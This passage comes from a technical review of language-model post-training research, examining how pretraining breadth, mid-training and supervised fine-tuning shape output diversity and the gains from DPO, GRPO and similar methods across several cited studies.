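The winning style wasn't always the most common one at the start. With four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the small model began with 62% of its solutions in that style and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet TinyGSM won. A simple calculation explains how this can happen. If a model has two styles with fixed accuracies a and b, and uses the first with probability q, the exact policy gradient changes the log-odds of the first style in proportion to

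$$q(1-q)(a-b).$$

The more accurate style therefore gains ground even if it starts out less common.

Initial accuracy didn't always determine which style came to dominate, either. With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the small model settled on that style although TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at first, and its final accuracy was lower than with four copies. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three sets settled on ordinary language, even though that was its rarest style and TinyGSM code was more accurate. The simple calculation can't produce these outcomes because it assumes that accuracy within each style stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model favored ordinary language because it was better than the small model at solving problems that way. If so, a style can come to dominate because its accuracy can improve more.

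Zhao and colleagues also tested the 1-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, which is harder than the GSM8K problems used for PPO. The last column of this table shows the factor by which the odds of a correct answer rose:

| Solved problems in the mixture | Before PPO | After PPO | Gain (points) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% | 4.0 | 1.5 |
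| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| All three sets | 33.4% | 43.8% | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| OpenMathInstruct2 and MMQA, another set of solved problems | 34.6% | 44.4% | 9.8 | 1.5 |

The mixtures with OpenMathInstruct2 gained about twice as many percentage points as the others. But OpenMathInstruct2 includes problems generated from MATH's training questions, so it differs in style but is also close to the test. The odds rose by similar factors in four of the five rows, so the larger gains in points may simply reflect higher starting scores. Adding OpenMathInstruct1 to the other two sets made almost no difference.

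On GSM8K, the results depended on model size. For the small model, repeating TinyGSM up to eight times in the pretraining data raised both the final accuracy and the gain from PPO. Zhao and colleagues conclude that repeating suitable data may help more than adding different data. At 1 billion parameters, however, a mixture of TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 did better after PPO than TinyGSM alone or a mixture without TinyGSM. A larger model may be better at learning from several styles. But adding a set of problems also increased the amount of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

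### More text from the same mixture

Researchers can separate the effect of the amount of pretraining text from the effect of its breadth by comparing checkpoints from a single run, which have read different amounts of the same mixture. Bansal and colleagues took checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model from their comparison of sizes and trained each with GRPO on grade-school problems.

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Some random seeds failed on checkpoints with 4 to 10 billion tokens, and the researchers report the successful ones. Two runs from the same checkpoint had nearly identical training rewards, but one model improved greatly on the test and the other hardly at all.

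Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before GRPO also had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and MATH. Bansal and colleagues suggest using the base model's pass@k to predict, with little compute, whether training will work. It predicts the final score but not necessarily the gain, because models that start higher would also finish higher if they all gained the same amount.

In these experiments, applying GRPO directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and GRPO then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the supervised stage had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning mainly refined what the model had learned.

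The rise in pass@32 doesn't necessarily contradict Yue and colleagues' finding that base models catch up when both models get many attempts, because catching up often took tens or hundreds of attempts. The checkpoints were also weaker than the fully pretrained Qwen models in that study, so they had more room to gain coverage.

Sampling more answers per prompt during GRPO did not make up for a weak base model. Bansal and colleagues trained an existing OLMo2 model with 5 and with 64 answers per prompt, and the final scores were similar, even on problems the model rarely solved.

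### Adding text before reinforcement learning

Direct GRPO was less successful on MATH, where Bansal and colleagues' larger model gained no more than the smaller one. But a new 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained with another 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning, gained substantially more than either. The extra tokens made the pretraining mixture more concentrated on mathematics, raising the share of high-quality mathematics from about 20% of the original 50 billion tokens to roughly a third of the new total. At least 1.1 billion of the added tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems.

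Other researchers add such text through mid-training, which is more next-token training between the main pretraining and fine-tuning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used it in *OctoThinker* to investigate why reinforcement learning improves some model families much more than others. Under the same GRPO recipe, Qwen2.5-3B improved substantially on mathematics, while Llama-3.2-3B improved only slightly and got worse on GSM8K. The Llama model tended to give its final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

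Wang and colleagues trained the Llama model on 20 billion tokens from one of several collections of mathematical web pages before applying GRPO. GRPO improved the model greatly when it had been trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro, but only marginally when it had been trained on FineMath-4plus. The model trained on FineMath-4plus also went back to repeating itself. The quality of the text therefore mattered even when its subject and amount stayed the same.

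In another experiment, the researchers continued training on a larger version of the better collection for up to 100 billion tokens. The checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same on ordinary tests before GRPO, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint scored higher afterwards.

Their full recipe used 200 billion tokens, 72.5% of them from that larger collection, followed by 20 billion tokens that included worked solutions. One version had long solutions, one short solutions and one a mixture. Before GRPO, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the broader mixture had the highest average of the three on four core tests (27.3%, against 25.5% with short solutions and 23.5% with long ones). After GRPO, the model trained on long solutions did slightly better than the other two and about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

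Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested mid-training more widely in *PRISM*, on seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters from the Granite, Llama, Mistral and Nemotron-H families. Mid-training on about 27 billion tokens of general text, mathematics, code and science raised the average mathematics score by 17 to 41 percentage points before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning to four of the base models without mid-training, three stayed near zero on AIME. After the same reinforcement learning, Granite-3.3 scored about 37 points lower in mathematics without mid-training than with it.

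That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of mid-training. For reinforcement learning in mathematics, Runwal and colleagues kept only problems that the mid-trained Granite model solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A base model might almost never solve such problems, and would then rarely get a training signal from them. Easier problems might have helped the base models considerably.

### Breadth or closeness to the test

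The most direct evidence about breadth comes from another comparison by Runwal and colleagues. They gave three models mid-training with either mathematics and code or mathematics, code and science, on about the same total number of tokens. All of them then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code only. The science test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

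| Model and mid-training data | Science before → after | Gain | Mathematics before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, without science | 19.5 → 23.1 | 3.5 | 38.0 → 42.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with science | 21.0 → 34.0 | 13.0 | 36.4 → 39.8 | 3.3 |
| Granite-3.3-8B, without science | 19.0 → 35.5 | 16.5 | 45.0 → 53.2 | 8.2 |
| Granite-3.3-8B, with science | 29.1 → 52.9 | 23.7 | 48.8 → 52.0 | 3.3 |
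| Mistral-7B, without science | 16.0 → 29.1 | 13.1 | 29.3 → 48.6 | 19.3 |
| Mistral-7B, with science | 24.1 → 40.9 | 16.8 | 41.3 → 48.3 | 7.0 |

With science in the mid-training data, all three models gained more on the science test, even though the later reinforcement learning contained no science. In mathematics, all three gained less and finished slightly lower. Gains in code differed by about one point or less. The added text consisted of worked scientific reasoning, and its similarity to the test of scientific reasoning seems to explain these results better than breadth does. If breadth itself made models easier to improve, they should have gained more in mathematics and code too.

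The Granite and Mistral models with science data scored 4 and 12 points higher in mathematics before reinforcement learning, so they had less left to gain. Their smaller gains in mathematics therefore don't mean that breadth did harm, since it may have produced the improvement earlier.

The science scores also need caution. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, and most of the scores before reinforcement learning were below that. Some of the later gain may come from giving a readable answer rather than from answering the science questions better. Each final score is also from the best checkpoint of its run, which makes small differences unreliable.

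Runwal and colleagues conclude that mid-training data matter more than reinforcement learning data. For Granite, adding science to mid-training raised the overall average by 5.6 points, while adding it to reinforcement learning lowered the average by 0.2 points. But the science test makes up a third of that average and accounts for nearly all of the rise. The result is therefore strong evidence that mid-training data affect the gain on related tests, but weak evidence of any wider benefit.

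The other studies mostly support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues varied the source of the worked problems in mid-training, sets derived from GSM8K and MATH led to better results after GRPO than a set derived from general web pages. They attribute this to the closer match with the tests. Raising the share of worked problems helped up to about 30% of the mixture but made little difference beyond that, which they attribute to repetition and a lack of diversity. If so, breadth within a subject may also matter, but they didn't test it separately.

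Breadth may also help provide closeness when a developer doesn't know which tasks a model will face. The developer can't select text close to all of them, but a broad collection is more likely to contain something relevant to each. Breadth would then help on average over many tasks, even if only the relevant text affected the result on any one test. Testing only on mathematics would show little of this benefit.

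Breadth could matter more in preference fine-tuning than these experiments suggest, because preference fine-tuning prompts range from recipes to legal questions and often have many good answers in different styles. But the mixtures Zhao and colleagues studied also show that training can quickly discard most of the styles a model has learned.

A cleaner test would pretrain two models on the same number of tokens, including an identical portion of text similar to the test data. The rest would cover the same subjects for both models, but in one style for the first and many styles for the second. Human ratings of each model's candidates, collected before preference fine-tuning, would show whether the extra styles had widened the reward spread or only changed the wording.

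## How supervised fine-tuning narrows the candidates before preference tuning

A base model's diversity helps preference fine-tuning only if supervised fine-tuning preserves it. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective reweights the probabilities of the supervised model, not those of the base model. Suppose a base model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time and supervised fine-tuning lowers this to 0.01%. Making the model always give that answer then requires a KL divergence of 9.2 nats instead of 4.6, because the penalty applies to any change from the supervised model, even one that restores the base model's behaviour.

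Supervised fine-tuning has benefits that can outweigh the loss of diversity. It raises the average quality of answers, and in 2023 experiments by Razin and colleagues, it also helped reinforcement learning overcome vanishing gradients.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The Olmo 3 model family is useful for finding which stages of training reduce diversity, because its developers released a checkpoint after every stage. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and contested questions of values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between answers.

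Seven of the checkpoints are the base model and three stages from each of two lines, Think and Instruct. For the Think line, the developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, all from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line starts from Think's supervised checkpoint and continues with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without written-out reasoning. Both lines then go through DPO and verifiable-reward training. The other six come from applying verifiable-reward training directly to the base model.

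The following changes are in percent of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the tasks:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Verifiable-reward training | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Directly from the base model | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Because the Instruct line begins at Think's supervised checkpoint, its loss of 38% is the net result of two rounds of supervised training. The first round left 38% of the base model's diversity, and the second raised this to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning on broader data can therefore restore some variety. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, their tasks and the presence of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The pattern also reverses on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word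 limit, and on WildBench, a test of difficult user requests. On both, the Instruct line lost more diversity at the supervised stage than Think did.

The checkpoints that skipped supervised fine-tuning kept nearly all their variety but solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

Karouzos and colleagues also made Think skip its reasoning, to test whether reasoning before answering was hiding variety that the model still had. On most tasks the answers stayed about as similar to one another as before, which suggests that training had changed what the model was likely to answer. On summarization, diversity roughly doubled, but the summaries became much worse. For news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, their win rate against reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%.

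The stage that removes the most diversity differs between model families. In *Mind the Gap: Conformative Decoding to Improve Output Diversity of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had the earlier OLMo and OLMo 2 models write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts and found that DPO reduced diversity most. On Olmo 3's story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning removed about half of the diversity in both lines, and DPO removed less than a tenth. How much of the base model's diversity reaches preference fine-tuning therefore depends on the supervised recipe, and losses in one model family don't reliably predict losses in another.

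### Why DPO removed little from the Think line

DPO removed less diversity in the Think line than in the Instruct line, partly because there was less left to remove. But it also removed a smaller share of what was left, about 11% in Think (4 of 38) compared with 37% in Instruct (23 of 62).

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's outputs have narrowed, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it already writes, so the two gradients that DPO subtracts from each other nearly cancel. They didn't measure the gradients, though, and the explanation works only if the training pairs resemble the model's own answers. Two answers from other models can differ greatly however narrow the starting model is. A simpler reason, based on the exact solution, may be that shifting probability among similar answers can't change their variety much.

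The results for individual tasks in the Instruct line support the idea that DPO removes the diversity that the supervised stage leaves. On the seven tasks where supervised fine-tuning had removed 47% or more of the base diversity, DPO removed at most another 15%. On the five where it had removed 20% or less, DPO removed between 42% and 63%. All these results come from the same DPO run, so differences in preference data can't explain the gap. GSM8K doesn't fit the pattern, because DPO increased diversity there.

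A small drop during DPO is therefore weak evidence that DPO preserves variety. It may only mean that the starting model had little left.

If variety helps, DPO should have improved the Instruct line more. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test this, but they report how often a judge model preferred each checkpoint's answers to the base model's:

| Task | Think, before → after DPO | Odds multiplied by | Instruct, before → after DPO | Odds multiplied by |
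|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 84.3% → 95.2% | 3.7 | 48.7% → 73.9% | 3.0 |
| PRISM (contested topics) | 92.5% → 95.7% | 1.8 | 84.0% → 93.1% | 2.6 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 96.8% → 98.0% | 1.6 | 93.1% → 96.9% | 2.3 |

Before DPO, the Instruct line was more varied than Think on all three tasks, and it gained more percentage points on each. But it also started lower each time, and on Alpaca the odds of winning rose more for Think. On WildBench the two lines started at similar scores. Think rose 0.8 points from 4.3, and Instruct rose 0.7 points from 4.5. Think was more varied on WildBench before DPO, with a semantic diversity of 0.160 against 0.129, so its slightly larger gain fits the argument, but a difference of 0.1 points is too small to be good evidence.

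### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

Supervised fine-tuning can reduce variety without removing anything useful. For example, if a base model gives eight similar right answers and eight unrelated wrong ones, training that removes the wrong ones leaves a much more uniform set.

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring semantic diversity twice, once over all 16 answers and once over the right ones only. Any drop that also appears among the right answers is a real narrowing. For the final Instruct model, their measurements give these results:

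| Task | All answers, base → final | Right answers only | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all of the lost variety on HumanEval came from removing programs that didn't work, while on IFEval most of it came from acceptable answers becoming more alike. The paper's own summary gives similar shares except on MBPP, where it attributes only 38% of the loss to acceptable answers becoming more alike.

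The two averages aren't quite comparable because they cover different sets of problems. A problem counts only if the model gives at least two right answers to it, and the base model often does so only for the easier problems.

The supervised stage also didn't reduce coverage on most of these tasks, at least within 16 attempts. On geometry problems from MATH, Think's semantic diversity fell by 46%, but the share of problems solved at least once rose from 50% to 60%. This share rose from 74% to 91% on IFEval and stayed at about 54% on MBPP. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it fell from 29% to 22%. For checkable tasks, a 62% loss of semantic diversity therefore greatly overstates the loss of good candidates. Good candidates can't be counted this way on open-ended tasks, so how many are lost there is unknown.

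### High scores after supervised fine-tuning can mislead

Developers with several supervised checkpoints usually continue with the one that scores highest. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in mathematics in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct on worked solutions in many ways, ran GRPO from each checkpoint, and averaged pass@1 over seven benchmarks.

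The checkpoint that scored highest after supervised fine-tuning was often not the best starting point for GRPO. Training Mistral on the same solutions for eight passes instead of two gave a higher score after supervised fine-tuning but a lower one after GRPO. Training on the shortest solutions raised its score faster than training on a random selection, but the final result was worse. Some repetition did help, as two passes over half of the examples beat one pass over all of them in most experiments, both before and after GRPO.

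A checkpoint with a higher pass@1 can have a lower pass@64 and give GRPO less to reinforce. Suppose one checkpoint always solves the same 45% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. The first checkpoint's pass@64 is also 45%, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce because every group of answers is all right or all wrong. The second checkpoint's pass@64 is almost 100%, and nearly every group contains both right and wrong answers, which GRPO can use.

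Kang and colleagues therefore tried pass@64 as a predictor of the score after GRPO. They also tried the loss on held-out worked solutions, which rises when a model begins to memorize its training examples. The table gives rank correlations with the final score, where 1 means that the predictor puts the checkpoints in exactly the right order:

| What varied between checkpoints | Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Held-out loss |
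|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | 0.94 | not comparable |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.98 | not comparable |

Comparing checkpoints by held-out loss works only when they were all trained on the same kind of data. Otherwise, a high loss may just mean that the held-out solutions differ in style from the training examples.

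The correlations are for the final score, not the gain, and the researchers measured pass@64 on the same benchmarks as the final score. They left Qwen3-4B out of the table because its score after GRPO hardly depended on the amount of supervised data. More passes over the same data raised its score before GRPO well above the base model's but lowered its score after GRPO. The experiments don't cover DPO or open-ended answers.

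The result seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 was a weaker guide to gains. But He and colleagues compared seven models from different families, whereas Kang and colleagues compared versions of the same model. So pass@k may be more useful for choosing between checkpoints than for comparing unrelated models.

### When supervised fine-tuning adds variety

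Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match example answers, so it should narrow the model's output only when those examples are less varied than what the model already writes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If people split evenly between two options, their collision probability is 0.5, while a model that picks one option 90% of the time scores 0.82, or 1.64 times the human value. The model is less varied than people when this ratio is above 1 and more varied when it is below 1.

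Four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families were asked to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group would. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 real answers, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. However, fine-tuning on a small dataset could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B began close to that level, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 early in fine-tuning before falling again.

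In a second experiment, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the models on programs that people had written for coding problems. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models' programs varied more in structure than people's did, and the two Gemma models' programs varied less. Fine-tuning moved all four models towards the human level.

Their analysis explains why errors can go in either direction. Let $p$ be the target probabilities for the next token, $\hat q$ the probabilities that a model has learned from a limited sample, and $b$ the average error $\mathbb{E}[\hat q] - p$ over many training runs. Then

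$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \hat q(a)^2\Big] - \sum_a p(a)^2 = \underbrace{\text{variance between runs}}_{\ge 0} + \underbrace{\sum_a b(a)^2}_{\ge 0} + 2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a).$$

The left side is the model's collision probability minus the target's. The first two terms on the right can only make the model less varied than its target, but the last can be negative and outweigh them. If the target gives two answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, and every run learns 60% and 40%, the three terms are 0, 0.08 and −0.24. They sum to −0.16, so the model is more varied than its target.

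They also prove that the gap in collision probability is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$, where $q$ is the fine-tuned model. A model within 0.01 nats of its target therefore has a collision probability within 0.1 of the target's. This bound is informative for a survey question with a few options. For long answers, the divergence easily exceeds 1 nat, and the bound guarantees nothing because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

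On this account, Think's outputs became less diverse because two related teachers wrote all its training examples, and Instruct regained diversity because its examples came from more sources. The experiments didn't include preference fine-tuning after this stage, so they don't show whether the added variety helps it. Training a model to match the full range of human answers can also teach it mediocre ones, which widens the spread of rewards without adding any answer better than those the model could already give.

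### Preference pairs from base and tuned models

The answers that a tuned model has stopped giving may still be common in its base model. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, describe a tuned Qwen3-4B that they asked to invent a monster for a game set underground. In ten tries, it produced ten versions of the same translucent child spirit. Their method, ReDiPO, uses the base model's answers to build preference pairs, then trains the tuned model on them with ordinary DPO. It has five steps:

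1. Draw 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the tuned model. The prompts were about 5,500 open questions, brainstorming requests and creative writing tasks.
2. Have the tuned model rewrite each base answer in its own style while keeping the idea.
3. Discard unsafe answers and those that a reward model scores well below the tuned model's average for that prompt.
4. Score each remaining answer by its distance from the most similar other answer.
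5. Pair answers whose rewards differ by no more than a set limit, label the more unusual one as preferred, and keep the quarter of the pairs with the largest difference in unusualness.

The fifth step turns the usual preference signal into a signal for variety. The researchers tested the method on three models and counted the distinct answers among ten samples on NoveltyBench. MT-Bench rates conversations from 1 to 10.

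| | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers, base model | 8.8 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| Distinct answers, tuned model | 2.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Distinct answers, after ordinary DPO | 2.6 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Distinct answers, after ReDiPO | 6.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| MT-Bench, tuned model → ReDiPO | 7.45 → 7.04 | 6.92 → 6.96 | 6.48 → 6.59 |
| IFEval, tuned model → ReDiPO | 81.7% → 81.2% | 82.3% → 84.3% | 74.3% → 68.4% |

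ReDiPO closed 55% to 72% of the gap in distinct answers between each tuned model and its base. The models also complied with slightly fewer harmful requests. Quality stayed about the same overall, though Llama's six-point drop on IFEval may be real. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences in quality are uncertain.

Samuel and colleagues removed parts of the method in tests on OLMo to see which ones mattered. When they paired the same filtered answers at random, the model gave only 5.8 distinct answers, compared with the tuned model's 5.6, so having the base model's answers in the data wasn't enough. Without the rewriting step, the model gave 6.6 distinct answers.

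The researchers set the limit on reward differences at 6, which is loose. If their reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, judges would prefer the better of two answers 6 points apart more than 99% of the time. Some pairs may therefore teach the model to prefer a clearly worse answer because it is unusual. Stricter limits gave slightly better MT-Bench scores but fewer distinct answers.

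ReDiPO has so far increased variety without showing a larger gain from preference tuning. Samuel and colleagues started from models that had already been fine-tuned, and they didn't follow ReDiPO with another round of training for quality. Such a round might not gain more either, because the method filters out weak answers and is designed to match the rest on quality, and choosing among equally good answers can't raise the reward. The variety can still be useful, for example to a game designer who wants ten different monsters rather than ten copies of one.

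## Comparing measured gains across models

If two base models have the same mean reward on the same prompts and their rewards are normally distributed, the model with more varied rewards gains more from best-of-16 sampling, which keeps the highest-reward answer of 16. This raises the mean reward by 1.77 standard deviations, so a model with a standard deviation of 1 gains 1.77, while a model with a standard deviation of 0.25 gains 0.44.

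A judge who always picks the better answer would report the same win rate for both models. The best of 16 answers beats a fresh answer from the same model 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time, however small the differences between the answers are.

Most judges are less certain when two answers are close. If they follow the Bradley-Terry model, the win rate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(s\,(M - Z)\big)\big],$$

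where $s$ is the reward spread, $M$ is the largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution and $Z$ is one further draw. This gives 81% for the varied model and 61% for the uniform one.

### What each measure hides

A model's win rate over its starting point can give no indication of how much it improved. Judge models make this worse, because one that always gives the same verdict on a pair is closer to a perfectly consistent judge, even when its verdicts are wrong. If the same reward model selects and judges the answers, the win rate is 94% even if the reward model's scores are unrelated to quality.

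Comparing both models against the same opponent avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the opponent. In the table, the strong opponent's answers always have a reward 2 above the two models' starting average, and the weak opponent's answers always have a reward 2 below it. The judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| | Varied model | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in reward | 1.77 | 0.44 |
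| Win rate over its own start | 81% | 61% |
| Win rate over the strong opponent | 16% → 44% | 12% → 17% |
| Win rate over the weak opponent | 84% → 97% | 88% → 92% |

Against the strong opponent, the varied model's win rate rises by 29 percentage points and the uniform model's by 5. Against the weak opponent, the gains are smaller, at 13 and 4 points, because win rates cannot exceed 100%.

The increase in the log-odds of winning depends less on the opponent. It is 1.5 or 1.9 for the varied model and 0.42 or 0.46 for the uniform one, close to the true gains. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for a single pair of answers equal the difference in their rewards. The match is only approximate because a reported win rate averages over many pairs.

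For tests with right and wrong answers, the choice of measure can change which model seems to gain most. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Clarity*, trained three models with DAPO and averaged their scores over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before → after | Gain (points) | Relative improvement | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.0% → 42.1% | 20.1 | 91% | 2.6 |
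| OctoThinker-8B | 14.3% → 27.8% | 13.5 | 94% | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% → 21.3% | 2.5 | 13% | 1.2 |

Qwen gained the most in percentage points and in odds, while OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mid-training in mathematics, had a slightly larger relative improvement. On AIME 2024 alone, Qwen rose from 5.5% to 12.2% and OctoThinker from 1.5% to 4.9%. Qwen's gain was twice as large in points, but its odds rose by a factor of 2.4, compared with 3.4 for OctoThinker. Relative improvement favours models that start low, since going from 1% to 2% is the same relative improvement as going from 40% to 80%.

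Log-odds can also mislead when they are calculated from success rates averaged over problems. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another solves half of the problems 99% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. Both score 50%. If training multiplies the odds of success by 7.4 on every problem, the first model rises to 88% and the second only to 53%. If we calculated the odds from these averages, training would appear to have had almost no effect on the second model. The change in log-odds should be calculated separately for each problem, with enough samples to estimate each success rate.

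Tulu3-8B-SFT gained more than Qwen3-8B from the same DPO recipe, whether the gain is measured in percentage points or in odds. Tulu's odds of beating the common opponent rose by a factor of 2.3, and Qwen's rose by a factor of 1.2. Neither measure shows why Tulu gained more.

### Gains that recur across training runs

If the starting model partly determines the gains, different training runs from that model should improve performance on the same problems. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested this with eight runs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Most were checkpoints that different research groups had published after training with verifiable rewards. Duan sampled each trained model 64 times per problem and focused on competition problems that the starting model solved at least once but in less than 10% of attempts.

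To measure agreement, Duan split the runs from one starting model into two halves, averaged the gain on each problem within each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. If that correlation is $r$, the reliability of the average over all runs is

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r},$$

and no prediction made before training can be expected to correlate with that average by more than $\sqrt{R}$. An $r$ of 0.68, for instance, gives a ceiling of 0.90. The actual ceilings for independent runs were 0.89 and 0.90, so the runs largely agreed on which problems improved.

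The two starting models' average gains were only weakly correlated (0.25) across the 152 problems that both solved between 0% and 50% of the time. The DeepSeek model is itself a fine-tuned version of the Qwen one, so fine-tuning seems to have changed which problems were easy to improve. But Duan also allowed the DeepSeek model ten times as many tokens per answer, which may have lowered the correlation.

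Some of the agreement between runs came from formatting. The Qwen model often failed to finish with a final answer in the required form, and training corrected this. The main analysis leaves out problems where more than a quarter of Qwen's answers had this fault. The effect shared between runs accounts for 36% of the variation in a single run's gains in that analysis, and 87% when those problems are included.

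The theory poorly predicts which problems improve. With right-or-wrong rewards, ranking these rarely solved problems by reward spread is the same as ranking them by starting success rate. Under the exact solution, a moderate shift should always produce a larger gain on a problem with a higher starting rate. In Duan's data, the rank correlation between starting success rate and gain was only 0.19 for the DeepSeek model and 0.29 for the Qwen model.

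The correlation is weak partly because these were new problems, so any improvement had to carry over from the training problems. Sampling error also weakens it, because overestimating a starting rate reduces the calculated gain. Even so, the reward spread on a problem is evidently a poor guide to how much a model will improve on it. Among problems that the DeepSeek model already solved more than half the time, the correlation was −0.79, because there was little room for improvement.

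Two other predictors did better. The success rate of a larger model from the same family had correlations of 0.52 and 0.45 with the average gain. When Duan predicted one run at a time, the gains of a single existing checkpoint from another group predicted 17 of the 18 runs better than the best signal computed from the starting model.

Final scores were much easier to predict than gains. The signals available before training captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, but only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains. So studies that found pass@k before training predicted the final score are weak evidence that pass@k predicts gains.

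The method also mattered. Average gains from the same Qwen model ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points across the ten runs.

### The same problems with different reliability

Sun and colleagues gave the trained Qwen and OctoThinker models 256 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. OctoThinker solved 71.4% of the problems Qwen solved, and Qwen solved 90.9% of the problems OctoThinker solved. On most of the problems both solved, Qwen was right more often. The measured difference between the two families would therefore be smaller with many attempts per problem than with one.

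Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call distributional clarity. They score each answer by its average probability per token (the geometric mean) and ask whether the scores of right and wrong answers form separate groups. For one answer, let $a$ be its average distance from the other scores in its own group and $b$ its average distance from those in the other group. The silhouette coefficient is the mean over all answers of

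$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

If two right answers score 0.80 and 0.82 and two wrong ones score 0.60 and 0.62, the coefficient is 0.90. It would also be 0.90 if the wrong answers scored higher, so for training the researchers make it negative in that case.

Qwen separated right from wrong answers more clearly than the other two models. It was right 52.3% of the time on problems with a positive coefficient and 6.5% of the time on the rest. But these figures come from a model already trained with DAPO, and they relate the separation to accuracy rather than to the gain. The training might have produced much of the separation.

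To test whether clarity matters, the researchers gave problems with low clarity more weight during training. This raised the average by 0.9 points for Qwen, 2.3 for OctoThinker and 1.0 for Llama. For OctoThinker, giving more weight to problems with a low success rate raised the average by 0.9 points, and random weights lowered it by 0.3. These results support their explanation, although most of the differences are small and could be partly due to chance.

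Qwen gained the most of the three models, even though its correct solutions used the fewest distinct methods, especially on hard problems. Sun and colleagues found that many of the other models' extra methods were invalid reasoning that happened to end in the right answer. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that variety helps, since having more methods among correct answers doesn't guarantee more useful variety.

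Llama's small gain can't be attributed to its model family alone, because its training also differed. Llama was trained on the MATH dataset and the other two models on DAPO-Math-17k, and only Llama had already been instruction-tuned.

### Gains from uninformative rewards

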